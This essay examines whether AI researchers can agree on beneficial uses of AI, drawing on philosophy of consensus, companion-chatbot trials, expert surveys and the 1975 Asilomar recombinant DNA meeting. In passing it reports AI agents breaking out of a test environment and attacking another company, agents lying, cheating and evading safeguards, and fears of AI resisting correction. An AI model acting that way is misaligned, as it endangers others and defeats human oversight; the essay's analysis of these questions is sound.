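# Can scientists agree on beneficial uses of AI? The attempts so far and the record of comparable fields

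## What a scientific consensus is and what agreement on good uses of AI would involve

A scientific consensus is general agreement among the experts in a field, based on evidence accumulated over time. Courts and governments rely on it when they must choose between rival experts whose work they cannot check. Since 2015, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have tried to reach a more ambitious agreement about which uses of their technology are safe and beneficial. They have drafted principles, signed open letters, and written assessment reports and expert guidelines. Geneticists, virologists, nuclear physicists and climate scientists made similar attempts earlier, and the results can now be examined.

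People in these debates use "consensus" to mean several different things. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Rishi Bommasani, 2025) distinguishes consensus formation from evidence generation and evidence synthesis. Researchers generate evidence through experiments, theory and evaluations. In evidence synthesis, they gather and weigh existing studies to state what is known, without creating any new agreement. In consensus formation, experts work through their disagreements until they can state a common position, or at least say where they still differ. Bommasani, writing before the United Nations set up its scientific panel on AI, found no established process for forming consensus on AI policy and wanted NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, to start one.

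Consensus does not require unanimity. A few scientists deny that HIV causes AIDS, but the philosopher Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), counts the claim as a consensus because treatment, prevention and university teaching are based on it. He calculates that if each of 100 people independently has a 95 per cent chance of accepting a claim, the chance that all 100 accept it is about 0.6 per cent, while the chance that at least 90 do is about 99 per cent. Some dissent is therefore normal in a large field, even where the evidence is good.

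A vote only counts opinions, and Miller's later review, *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, gives the example of the Indiana House of Representatives, which voted in 1897 to redefine pi. Miller also draws on the social epistemologist Steve Fuller to describe a related weakness in surveys of experts. Respondents may reach the same answer separately and for private reasons, some may understand the question differently, and a pollster can change the level of agreement by rewording the question. The Delphi method, in which experts rate statements anonymously over repeated rounds until they reach a preset level of agreement, probably reduces this problem without removing it.

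A consensus statement is a text that a group of experts endorses together. The rest of their field may not agree with it, and sometimes the experts themselves disagree. In 1956 the US National Academy of Sciences issued a report by leading geneticists on the dangers of atomic radiation. *Three Criteria for Consensus Conferences* (Stegenga, 2014) recounts that the panel's estimates of the danger differed by a factor of more than a thousand, yet the published report claimed "no disagreement as to fundamental conclusions". The geneticists worried that physicists would take over the subject if geneticists appeared divided, and they doubted that the public could cope with uncertainty.

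### When agreement is a sign of knowledge

The radiation report illustrates one of three ways in which Miller says experts can agree without sharing knowledge, which is that agreeing suits them. They may also be right by luck, like someone who reads the correct time off a broken watch. Or circumstances may lead them all to the same mistake. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical researchers held that excess acid caused peptic ulcers. A prominent scientist had apparently refuted the rival theory that bacteria caused them. Accepted physiology made it seem unlikely that bacteria could survive in the stomach. Drug companies were selling patients patented antacids for years at a time and had little interest in a cure that took one course of antibiotics. These pressures were independent, but all favoured the same mistake. In 1984 Barry Marshall tried to overturn the consensus by infecting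 himself with the bacteria and curing himself with antibiotics.

Miller answers with an inference to the best explanation. When three conditions all hold, shared knowledge is a better explanation for an agreement than luck, convenience or shared error.

He calls the first social calibration, which means that the parties use the same standards of evidence, formalism and basic picture of what they are studying. They need not share every belief. Physicists, for example, disagree about what quantum mechanics means but accept the same equations. Miller contrasts this with the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo. Its final document left terms such as "women's empowerment" and "family planning" open to several readings, so that very different groups could act as if they agreed. The phrase "beneficial AI" lends itself to this kind of agreement.

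The next condition, apparent consilience of evidence, means that several kinds of evidence all seem to support the claim, and that nobody in the group is ignoring or suppressing evidence against it. Miller asks only for apparent consilience because scientists have no single accepted method for weighing different kinds of evidence.

His remaining condition is social diversity. Suppose population studies and chemical analyses all indicate that passive smoking is harmless, and a reader then learns that tobacco companies paid for all of them. The evidence looks as consistent as before, but the funding now explains the agreement at least as well as the truth of the claim does. An agreement that includes researchers without such ties deserves more trust.

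All three conditions are matters of degree. When a consensus does not meet them, the claim may still be true and supported by good evidence, but the agreement gives an outsider no additional reason to believe it.

Stegenga discusses the procedure of consensus conferences, meetings at which experts try to combine diverse and often contradictory evidence. He argues that participants should consider all the available evidence (Inclusivity) and assess it on several relevant criteria, such as freedom from bias and relevance to the hypothesis (Evidential Complexity). The meeting should also bring their judgements closer together (Constraint). To do this, they can narrow the range of reasonable estimates for some quantity and need not agree on a single number.

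Even so, this criterion is the one conferences seem to miss most often. In 2006 the Public Health Agency of Canada convened virologists, infectious-disease physicians, epidemiologists and occupational-health experts for two days to decide whether influenza spreads mainly by touch or through the air over long distances. They examined animal experiments, mathematical models, clinical experience and reports of outbreaks on aeroplanes, and they criticised each other's evidence in detail. They did not reach a settled view, and neither did similar meetings in the United States, in Britain and at the World Health Organization. The philosopher Miriam Solomon, whom Stegenga cites, thinks this is nearly inevitable, because a conference cannot produce agreement before the evidence is strong enough, and afterwards the field has usually agreed without one. Two cases are weak evidence about conferences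 in general, but Solomon's argument is a reason to expect more like them.

Miller and Stegenga disagree about diversity. Stegenga values a diverse group because it tends to bring in more evidence, and thinks that beyond that point more diversity only makes Constraint harder to reach. Miller thinks diversity is needed in its own right, because interests can shape the evidence itself. Miller's worry seems more pressing for AI. Bommasani concedes that NeurIPS depends extensively on industry funding and that companies are well represented among its attendees and leaders. If researchers in that community agreed that a product was harmless, an outsider would want to know how many of them had no connection with its makers.

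### Findings, priorities, principles and limits

Scientists who agree about AI may agree on a finding, a research priority, a principle or a limit on conduct. A finding is a claim about the world, such as that a month of daily conversation with a chatbot leaves loneliness unchanged. A research priority is a view about which questions should get money and time next. A principle is a general commitment, such as that AI should serve the well-being of its users. A limit on conduct restricts a specific act, such as offering a chatbot companion to children.

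The tests that Miller and Stegenga propose apply directly only to findings, because they concern how well evidence supports a hypothesis. Priorities depend both on findings and on what people care about. Principles are easy to sign as long as their key words stay vague, as they did in Cairo. Limits are harder to agree on because someone has to give something up. Agreement on one of these does not guarantee agreement on another. Two psychologists may accept the same estimate of a product's harm and still disagree about whether to ban it.

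The claim that some use of AI is beneficial is partly empirical and partly a value judgement. Anna Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, calls such statements "mixed claims". A mixed claim is an empirical hypothesis about a cause or a correlation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgement. One of her examples is the claim that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. To test it, a researcher must first decide what well-being is, and psychologists offer three main conceptions: a favourable balance of positive over negative emotion, satisfaction with one's life, and good functioning, which includes competence, relationships and a sense of meaning.

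The choice restricts what the researcher can discover. Someone who relies on questionnaires about life satisfaction will never find a constant complainer whose life is going well, and someone who records only pleasant and unpleasant feelings will never find a tortured artist who is flourishing. Calling a use of AI "beneficial" involves the same kind of choice, so people who agree that AI should be beneficial may have quite different results in mind.

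### A companion chatbot for lonely people

If a company offers lonely people a chatbot as a companion, how the chatbot affects them is an empirical question, and researchers have begun to measure the effects. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran two randomised trials with adults in the UK. They adjusted a language model's internal activations to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. In one trial, 2,028 people talked to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single conversation.

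At the first session, users rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Users' sadness when conversations ended, which the team took as a sign of attachment, rose over the month, and rose faster with the warmer versions. Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve psychosocial health. A researcher who equated well-being with enjoyment might therefore record an early gain, while one who looked for better functioning would record none.

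The participants were a cross-section of British adults, so the result may not hold for the loneliest people. Other evidence is mixed. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks of using Replika, a popular AI companion, with three weeks of playing a game. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial of this design with 183 participants, in which the companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people, and the word games were more habit-forming. However, *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites a study by De Freitas and colleagues in which an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as contact with another person.

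These studies compare the companion with different things (a colder chatbot, a word game or a human), so their results do not directly contradict each other. A lasting benefit for the average user remains unproven, but longer trials with lonely participants could show whether there is one.

It is much harder to find out how often the companion does grave harm. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) refers to a teenager's suicide in 2024 after extensive use of the service Character.ai, and Kirk and colleagues mention lawsuits that followed the deaths of young users. Individual cases do not show how common such deaths are or how far the chatbot caused them. Interviews and close readings of conversations help explain how the harm happens. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), one user was sad to be confiding in an AI because there seemed to be nobody else. Emotional dependence and relational harm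 occur together 25 times there, but this count does not give a rate per user.

A trial of ordinary size cannot supply one either. If 2,028 people use a chatbot and none of them comes to grave harm, the true risk could still be as high as about 1 in 700, by the usual 95 per cent standard. A risk of 1 in 100,000 would almost certainly produce no cases in such a trial, but it would mean a thousand cases among 100 million users. Companion services together already have hundreds of millions of users.

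Suppose researchers did establish that the companion gives mild comfort to most of its users and does grave harm to one in a million. Trials still couldn't determine how much weight the comfort of many should have against a disaster for a few, or whether attachment to a machine is a loss in itself, and whether the trade is worth making depends on both. There is also the question of who may decide: the user, a parent, the company, a regulator or a legislature.

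There is a strong case that scientists have no special authority on whether the trade is worth making or who has the right to decide. John Stuart Mill, whom Alexandrova quotes, held that a scientist's job is to show which means lead to which ends, and that "science alone will never qualify him for the decision" about whether those ends are worth pursuing. The philosopher Ernest Nagel wanted to keep such judgements out of science altogether. As Alexandrova reads him, scientists would say only that if well-being is life satisfaction, then a chatbot raises or lowers it by a certain amount, and would leave others to choose the definition.

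The worry is practical as well as logical. Alexandrova describes eminent economists who proposed to measure national well-being only by the population's balance of positive and negative emotions. Citizens who also value kindness, trust or justice could fairly object that the economists had used the authority of science to impose their own view of well-being. AI researchers who certified companion chatbots as beneficial would invite the same objection, and those who worked for the vendors would have a stake in the answer. Agreement among the researchers would do little to answer the objection, since people with similar training and employers may simply share the same preferences.

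Alexandrova rejects Nagel's strict division of labour because value judgements recur throughout a study, even in the wording of a questionnaire, and because scientists learn something about values from the facts they study. Developmental psychologists, for example, came to regard attachment as crucial to a child's well-being because they knew how institutions harmed orphans. This is a good reason to include scientists in the discussion, but it does not entitle them to the final say. *Can the science of well-being be value free?* argues that the legitimacy of such research depends on being open about its value judgements and including the relevant parties.

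Scientists can still do a good deal on their own authority. They can establish how the chatbot affects a stated group of users on a stated measure. They can also narrow the range of estimates for rare harms, which is all that Stegenga's Constraint requires. If the plausible range for grave harm ran from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million, people with similar values could reach opposite verdicts because they guessed differently, and a tighter range would remove that source of dispute. Scientists can also check whether a result holds under different definitions, as one of Alexandrova's rules for mixed claims recommends. If a companion chatbot left its users worse off in mood, life satisfaction and functioning, the verdict would not depend on how well-being is defined.

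Even estimating harm involves some value judgement. Richard Rudner in the 1950s, and more recently Heather Douglas, argued that how much evidence a scientist should demand depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, fairly weak evidence that a drug causes heart attacks may be enough to act on. By the same reasoning, a panel deciding when a companion chatbot counts as dangerous is also choosing which error it would rather make, and it should state that choice openly.

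### Agreement, conduct and outcome

A well-founded agreement may still change nothing. Attempts as different as a halt to laboratory work and a list of principles for AI can be compared on three measures: agreement, conduct and outcome. Agreement covers whether a text exists, who endorsed it, and how definite it is. Conduct covers what people did differently because of the text. Outcome covers whether that change in conduct affected events.

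If chatbot developers and psychologists jointly declared that AI companions should not foster dependence, that would count as agreement. Developers' conduct could then be judged by their models. Kirk and colleagues rated 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. If developers took the declaration seriously, later models should fall below that trend. The outcome would be fewer people in distress or worse than there would have been without the declaration, but because these harms are so rare, it may not be possible to make that comparison for years.

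Conduct may also change for reasons that have nothing to do with scientists. According to Kirk and colleagues, lawsuits over the deaths of young users led to urgent reforms of safeguards while the psychological effects of companion chatbots were still hotly contested.

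## How far AI researchers agree today

Surveys are the main evidence of what AI researchers agree on. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports one of the smaller surveys and also examines why researchers disagree. Its 111 respondents rated their agreement with nine statements about AI on a five-point scale. Most were academics working on machine learning. The rest included engineers and about ten AI safety researchers, who study how to stop AI systems from causing harm.

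Seventy-seven per cent agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" (the abstract gives 78), and only 17 per cent thought that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. But 43 per cent also agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. The 77 and 43 per cent add up to 120, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements. A researcher can think a risk is small and still think colleagues should be concerned about it. The wide agreement that researchers should be concerned does not extend to how large the risk is.

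Field found two clusters. People who expected future AIs to be "tools without their own goals or drives" also tended to think that the risks are overstated and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. They wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive sooner. The survey defined AGI as AI that does scientific research better than the best human scientists. People in the opposite cluster worried about catastrophe and expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

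The least concerned respondents also knew least about safety research. Of those who knew about "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent thought that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the others. Across the whole sample, 63 per cent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running.

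There is little evidence for Field's suggestion that some scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of only −0.23 with the view that risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation. The cause may also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. To test directly whether reading changes opinions, the survey gave each respondent a short passage chosen at random, either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article. The warnings had no clear effect. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result does not support the idea that better information would resolve the disagreement.

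### Safety research, risk and the pace of development

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. It ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces them, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, gives more detail. Seventy-two per cent of respondents wanted more or much more research on AI safety, but respondents disagreed about how fast AI should develop. Asked which global pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 29 per cent the current one and 34 per cent a slower one.

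Respondents also estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and the mean was about 18 per cent. Across three versions of the question, half the respondents gave at least 10 per cent and a quarter gave at least 25 per cent. Researchers agreed much more about harms that already exist. Considering the next thirty years, 83 per cent saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI making false information easier to spread, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

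*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey at University College London (UCL), seems at first to contradict these results. In June and July 2024, it collected 4,260 usable responses from researchers who had published AI papers. Only 3 per cent of the answers to its open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", were about existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs.

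The two results are compatible. Someone may put a 10 per cent chance on a catastrophe and worry more about fraud or propaganda, which are certain to happen. Answers to the open question were also so scattered that no single worry got much support. The 3 per cent may therefore leave out researchers who take extinction seriously but worry more about something else, and the median of 10 per cent does not show that extinction is their main worry.

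Researchers are divided on AGI. In the UCL survey, which did not define the term, 51 per cent agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24 per cent disagreed and the rest did neither. O’Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI and 77 per cent put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly.

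### Benefits and particular uses

Few AI researchers doubt that AI does some good. In the UCL survey, fewer than 1 per cent said that AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36 per cent of the British public in a 2023 survey. Eighty-seven per cent of the researchers thought that the benefits outweigh or balance the risks. Santa Cruz Works' *AI's Promise and Peril*, which relays an article in *Nature*, reports that 54 per cent expected more benefits than risks, so the 87 per cent includes many who see no net gain. In another survey, of 2,352 AI scientists, Bao and colleagues found that the largest group, 41 per cent, saw both high risks and high benefits.

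Views differ from one use to another. The UCL respondents clearly favoured government funding for AI in health care and education, and were much less enthusiastic about military AI. Between August and October 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts living in the United States (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*). Seventy-three per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years, but only about one in ten expected a positive effect on elections.

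These answers are about whole sectors, and a researcher who wants more money for medical AI may still disapprove of a particular diagnostic tool. More specific questions can reveal limits to researchers' support. Only a quarter of the UCL respondents thought that companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images, and more than 65 per cent wanted companies to get creators' explicit permission or let them opt out. Researchers in industry and in universities gave similar answers, although industry has an interest in cheap data.

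The public is much less optimistic than AI experts. In the Pew surveys, 56 per cent of experts but 17 per cent of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. Similar shares of experts (57 per cent) and adults (55 per cent) wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, and both groups worried more that government would regulate AI too little than too much. Agreement among researchers that AI is beneficial would therefore not mean that society agrees, even though the two groups share some worries.

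### Who answers the surveys

A survey can mislead if its list of invitees leaves out part of the field (sampling bias) or if the people who reply have different opinions from those who don't (non-response bias). Both problems are serious in surveys of AI researchers. There is no register of AI researchers, so survey teams build their lists from published papers and conference programmes. Portfolio notes that AI Impacts probably reached too few people at the companies building the most advanced systems, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the survey draws on. Of the UCL sample, 77 per cent worked at universities or research organisations.

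This gap matters because researchers' opinions vary with their employer. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but academics were more sceptical than company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. In the Pew survey, 60 per cent of university experts had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, against 39 per cent of experts in private business.

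The overall figure also depends on the mix of men and women surveyed. Among the Pew experts, 63 per cent of men and 36 per cent of women expected AI to be good for the country. With equal numbers of each, the overall figure would have been about 50 per cent rather than 56. Pollsters normally weight answers to match the population, but McClain and colleagues left theirs unweighted because they had no reliable figures for the make-up of the field.

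Non-response is harder to correct. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, and about 10 per cent of the recipients replied. Half of those who replied put the risk of extinction or disempowerment at 10 per cent or more. From the survey alone, the share of everyone invited who held that view could be anywhere from about 5 per cent, if all the non-respondents put the risk lower, to about 95 per cent, if they all put it at 10 per cent or more. Neither extreme is plausible. The UCL survey had an even lower response rate of 7.6 per cent, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire, and only 5.3 per cent of those invited finished it.

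The AI Impacts team looked for this bias in its 2023 round and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. That is some reassurance, though within each group worried researchers may still have been more likely to reply. Answers from people who chose to attend a public event on AI risk show how large such an effect could be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at Harvard, asked a slightly altered version of the extinction question before the event, gave a mean answer of 50.5 per cent, compared with the researchers' mean of 16.2 per cent in 2023. Differences in wording and date probably explain part of the gap. Even so, a survey with a low response rate is better evidence than an open letter, which shows who signed but not how many people declined.

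### What the questions measure

Small changes in wording can move the answers by decades. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, the median respondent gave an even chance that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. For automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the two answers are hard to reconcile. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts on AI systems have no track record in predicting AGI, so it is hard to know how much confidence either date deserves.

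Experts can also give the same probability for very different events. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years at 10 per cent, unless developers introduce more safeguards. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The AI Impacts median was also 10 per cent, but for human extinction or something comparably bad, with no deadline.

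A survey about the future of AI can end up measuring what experts expect other experts to say. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI had followed a scenario of rapid progress. The average answer was 23 per cent. The institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress and corrected its report after critics objected, according to a discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*. The difference matters because researchers are poor judges of what their colleagues think. In 2022 Michael and colleagues asked language-processing researchers for their own views and for their guesses about the views of others in the field. The guesses were often far off, and respondents greatly overestimated how many colleagues believed that scaling up existing methods would solve almost any important problem.

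Forecasts of nearer and more measurable events are closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a spring 2026 survey of members of the public, forecasters with strong records and the institute's experts. It asked how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year. The three groups' median answers were between 3 and 3.5 hours. The groups differed more on when the figure would reach eight hours, with the forecasters answering 2028, the experts 2030 and the public 2037.

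### Why the disagreement lasts

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a version of the "tool" view in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They regard AI as a technology that people can keep under control, and expect its effects to spread over decades because organisations are slow to change how they work. On this view, the main dangers come from how people use AI, and societies can handle them much as they handled those of earlier technologies. O'Donovan and colleagues think most researchers see AI this way, because their respondents worried mainly about misuse and other harms from deployment. But half of the respondents thought AGI inevitable, so many of them may not expect AI to remain a normal technology, even if other concerns come first for them.

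People in the opposite camp think that a sufficiently capable AI could pursue goals of its own and resist attempts to correct it. They can cite an incident from July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a test environment and attacked another AI company. This looks like an early case of losing control to someone who fears that outcome, but someone who thinks of AI as normal technology could call it the kind of security failure that better engineering and stricter liability would reduce. Both readings fit the facts. The two camps lack what Miller calls social calibration because they do not share a picture of what they are studying, so new evidence does less to bring them together than one might expect.

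Long discussions do not seem to help much either. The institute that runs the expert panel earlier organised an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify exactly what they disagree about. It brought together sceptics and people concerned about the risk of an AI catastrophe. After many hours of reading and discussion, neither side had moved far towards the other. The two sides had fairly similar expectations for the next few years, and much of their dispute was about the longer run, which no experiment could settle soon.

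### Whether science is too slow

If AI changes faster than researchers can settle questions about it, a consensus may come too late to be useful. An essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence makes this case with the example of Svante Arrhenius, who estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet. Something like a scientific consensus took roughly another eighty years to form. The essay argues that science is slow because it accepts only evidence strong enough to persuade people who start from different assumptions, and that a perceptive individual can reach the right answer much earlier from weaker evidence.

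In AI, even a well-designed experiment can go out of date before anyone repeats it. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial in which AI tools from early 2025 seemed to make software developers slightly slower. When METR tried to study tools from late 2025, the design no longer worked. Developers left the study or changed what they worked on rather than risk having to do their normal tasks without AI.

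The surveys are dated too. AI Impacts published its latest results 21 months after collecting them, and the UCL and Pew surveys also date from 2024. A more recent poll is too small to make up for this. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report by Playtech, describes answers that the outlet Cybernews collected from 103 researchers in early October 2026. Twenty-two per cent thought AGI already existed, 52 per cent thought it required a fundamental breakthrough, and nearly four in ten wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to cover the same poll, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping it.

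The essay on Planned Obsolescence also gives reasons for hope, because evidence about AI accumulates quickly too. Researchers used to argue about whether anyone would build AI agents or connect them to the internet, and now they can study thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating and getting around safeguards. The essay suggests that researchers may agree on enough, soon enough, to justify serious technical standards. It argues for keeping the demand for scientific evidence in policy, because dropping it would probably lead to vaccine bans sooner than to careful rules for AI.

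This reply is persuasive for questions about what present systems can do, which researchers can test in weeks or months. It is less persuasive on whether people could keep control of systems much more capable than today's, the question that divides the two camps, because the decisive evidence may not exist until someone has built such systems. Still, Arrhenius is a favorable example for those who would rather not wait, because he turned out to be right. The same slow standards also held back many early speculations that turned out to be wrong.

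The delay matters more for some decisions than for others. Governments can fund more safety research without waiting for agreement on whether the risk is 1 per cent or 25 per cent, since people at both ends of that range may think it worth the money, and most of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey wanted more of it. Slowing AI down would mean giving up or postponing benefits that nearly all of them expect. Whether that is worth doing depends much more on the size of the risk, which the researchers disagree about widely.

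## Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting of 1975

In July 1974, eleven biologists working in the United States asked colleagues throughout the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining DNA from different organisms. Nobody had shown the experiments to be dangerous. In February 1975, about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in Pacific Grove, California. They had almost no data on the risk, but they agreed on rules under which most of the work could go ahead. The meeting became a model for other fields, and AI researchers met at the same site in 2017 to discuss principles of their own.

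### From one experiment to a moratorium

The dispute began in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University. Berg wanted to use SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to carry a bacterial gene into animal cells. His graduate student Janet Mertz was interested in whether bacteria could reproduce the virus's DNA. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts that Mertz discussed the plans at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in June 1971. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. The bacterium was *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, and SV40 could make human cells in culture look like tumour cells.

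Accounts differ on whether Berg meant to put the hybrid DNA into bacteria. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says he had no such plan, while Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, calls this the natural next step. Either way, he consulted colleagues and held off because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe. He had some reason for doubt, since many of the biochemists entering the field had little training in handling microbes. Fredrickson describes laboratories where people kept viruses on open tables and drew up cultures by mouth, with only a cotton plug in the pipette to protect them.

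By the summer of 1973 the problem had spread beyond one laboratory. Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put a gene for antibiotic resistance on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy and can pass to one another. They inserted the plasmid into *E. coli*, where the gene worked. Boyer described the methods that June at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids, and his audience realized that they could now combine DNA from almost any two organisms. A majority voted to express concern, and the conference's chairs, Singer and Soll (1973), wrote to the president of the National Academy of Sciences that some of the new molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public. They suggested a study committee, and the Academy put Berg in charge of it.

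The committee's letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), asked scientists to defer two types of experiment until someone had evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain them. Type 1 would give antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, to bacteria that lacked it. Type 2 would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. Berg's SV40 work came close to Type 2. The signatories did not ask anyone to defer joining ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA, but they wanted researchers to weigh such plans carefully, because animal cells often contain sequences resembling those of tumour viruses. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

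The letter concedes that the concern was based on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. Grace reports that the committee kept the list short partly so that other scientists would accept it.

Nobody enforced the moratorium and many scientists protested, yet both Grace and the National Library of Medicine report that everyone observed it. Since nobody monitored compliance, this can only mean that no breach became known. But researchers could hardly have published results obtained by breaking the moratorium, so they had much less reason to break it. The National Library of Medicine calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. Time's *Doomsday* mentions a partial precedent from 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany. Berg's committee went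 further and asked scientists to stop the experiments themselves.

### The meeting and its dissenters

The conference ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, counts 155 participants, of whom 83 came from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. The organisers invited people who were doing or planning recombinant DNA research, experts who could help assess its hazards, and others chosen by the session chairs. Working groups had met beforehand to draft papers on plasmids, on animal viruses and on the DNA of higher organisms.

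On the last evening several lawyers spoke. One of them, Roger Dworkin, who had written to Berg to ask for a place on the programme, explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if the research harmed someone. According to Grace, the talk frightened its listeners and encouraged them to produce recommendations the next day.

The organisers did not expect a consensus. They drafted a provisional statement and, as Grace recounts, meant to present it as their own without a vote. The participants insisted on a vote, debated the draft section by section and voted by show of hands. An overwhelming majority agreed that most of the research could proceed under suitable safeguards. The organisers then revised the text to reflect the votes and later written comments, and some participants disliked the changes.

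James Watson, Joshua Lederberg and Stanley Cohen voted against the statement, though Watson and Cohen had both signed the 1974 letter. *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (McElheny, 2015) reports that Watson and Lederberg objected to regulating risks that nobody could quantify. The objection has some force, because without an estimate of the danger, nobody can tell whether a precaution is too weak or a waste of effort, and a rule that starts without evidence may be hard to repeal. The majority responded by calling the rules provisional and proposing yearly meetings to reassess them.

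Cohen and Boyer also criticised the process. Drawing on their accounts, the writer Henry Bourne suggests that the atmosphere was so unpleasant that some scientists were afraid to speak or vote as they believed. Two critics' recollections cannot show how common this fear was, but a show of hands does let everyone in the room see who dissents. The Delphi method uses anonymous ratings partly to avoid such pressure.

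One working group also disagreed with the recommendations, and the organisers would not publish its view at length beside the main text. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, suggests that the organisers feared open disagreement would invite outsiders to take control. The geneticists who wrote the radiation report of 1956 had a similar motive for hiding their differences.

### Matching containment to risk

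The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* is based on two principles. Researchers should consider containment when they design an experiment, and the effectiveness of the containment should match the estimated risk. Participants could therefore accept these principles even though they disagreed about how dangerous the work was.

Physical containment came in four levels. For minimal-risk work, laboratory workers wore coats, disinfected contaminated material, and did not eat, drink or smoke. Low-risk work also required a ban on pipetting by mouth, restricted access, and safety cabinets for procedures likely to create a spray. For moderate-risk work, workers also needed gloves, filters on vacuum lines, and a laboratory with negative air pressure, which keeps air from leaking out. A high-risk laboratory had airlocks and treated its waste, and everyone changed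 clothes on entering and showered on leaving.

Under biological containment, researchers would use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, with vectors (the plasmids or viruses that carry foreign DNA into a cell) that could grow only in those bacteria. The participants thought that these bacteria and vectors could make the work safer "by many orders of magnitude", and promised to share them freely.

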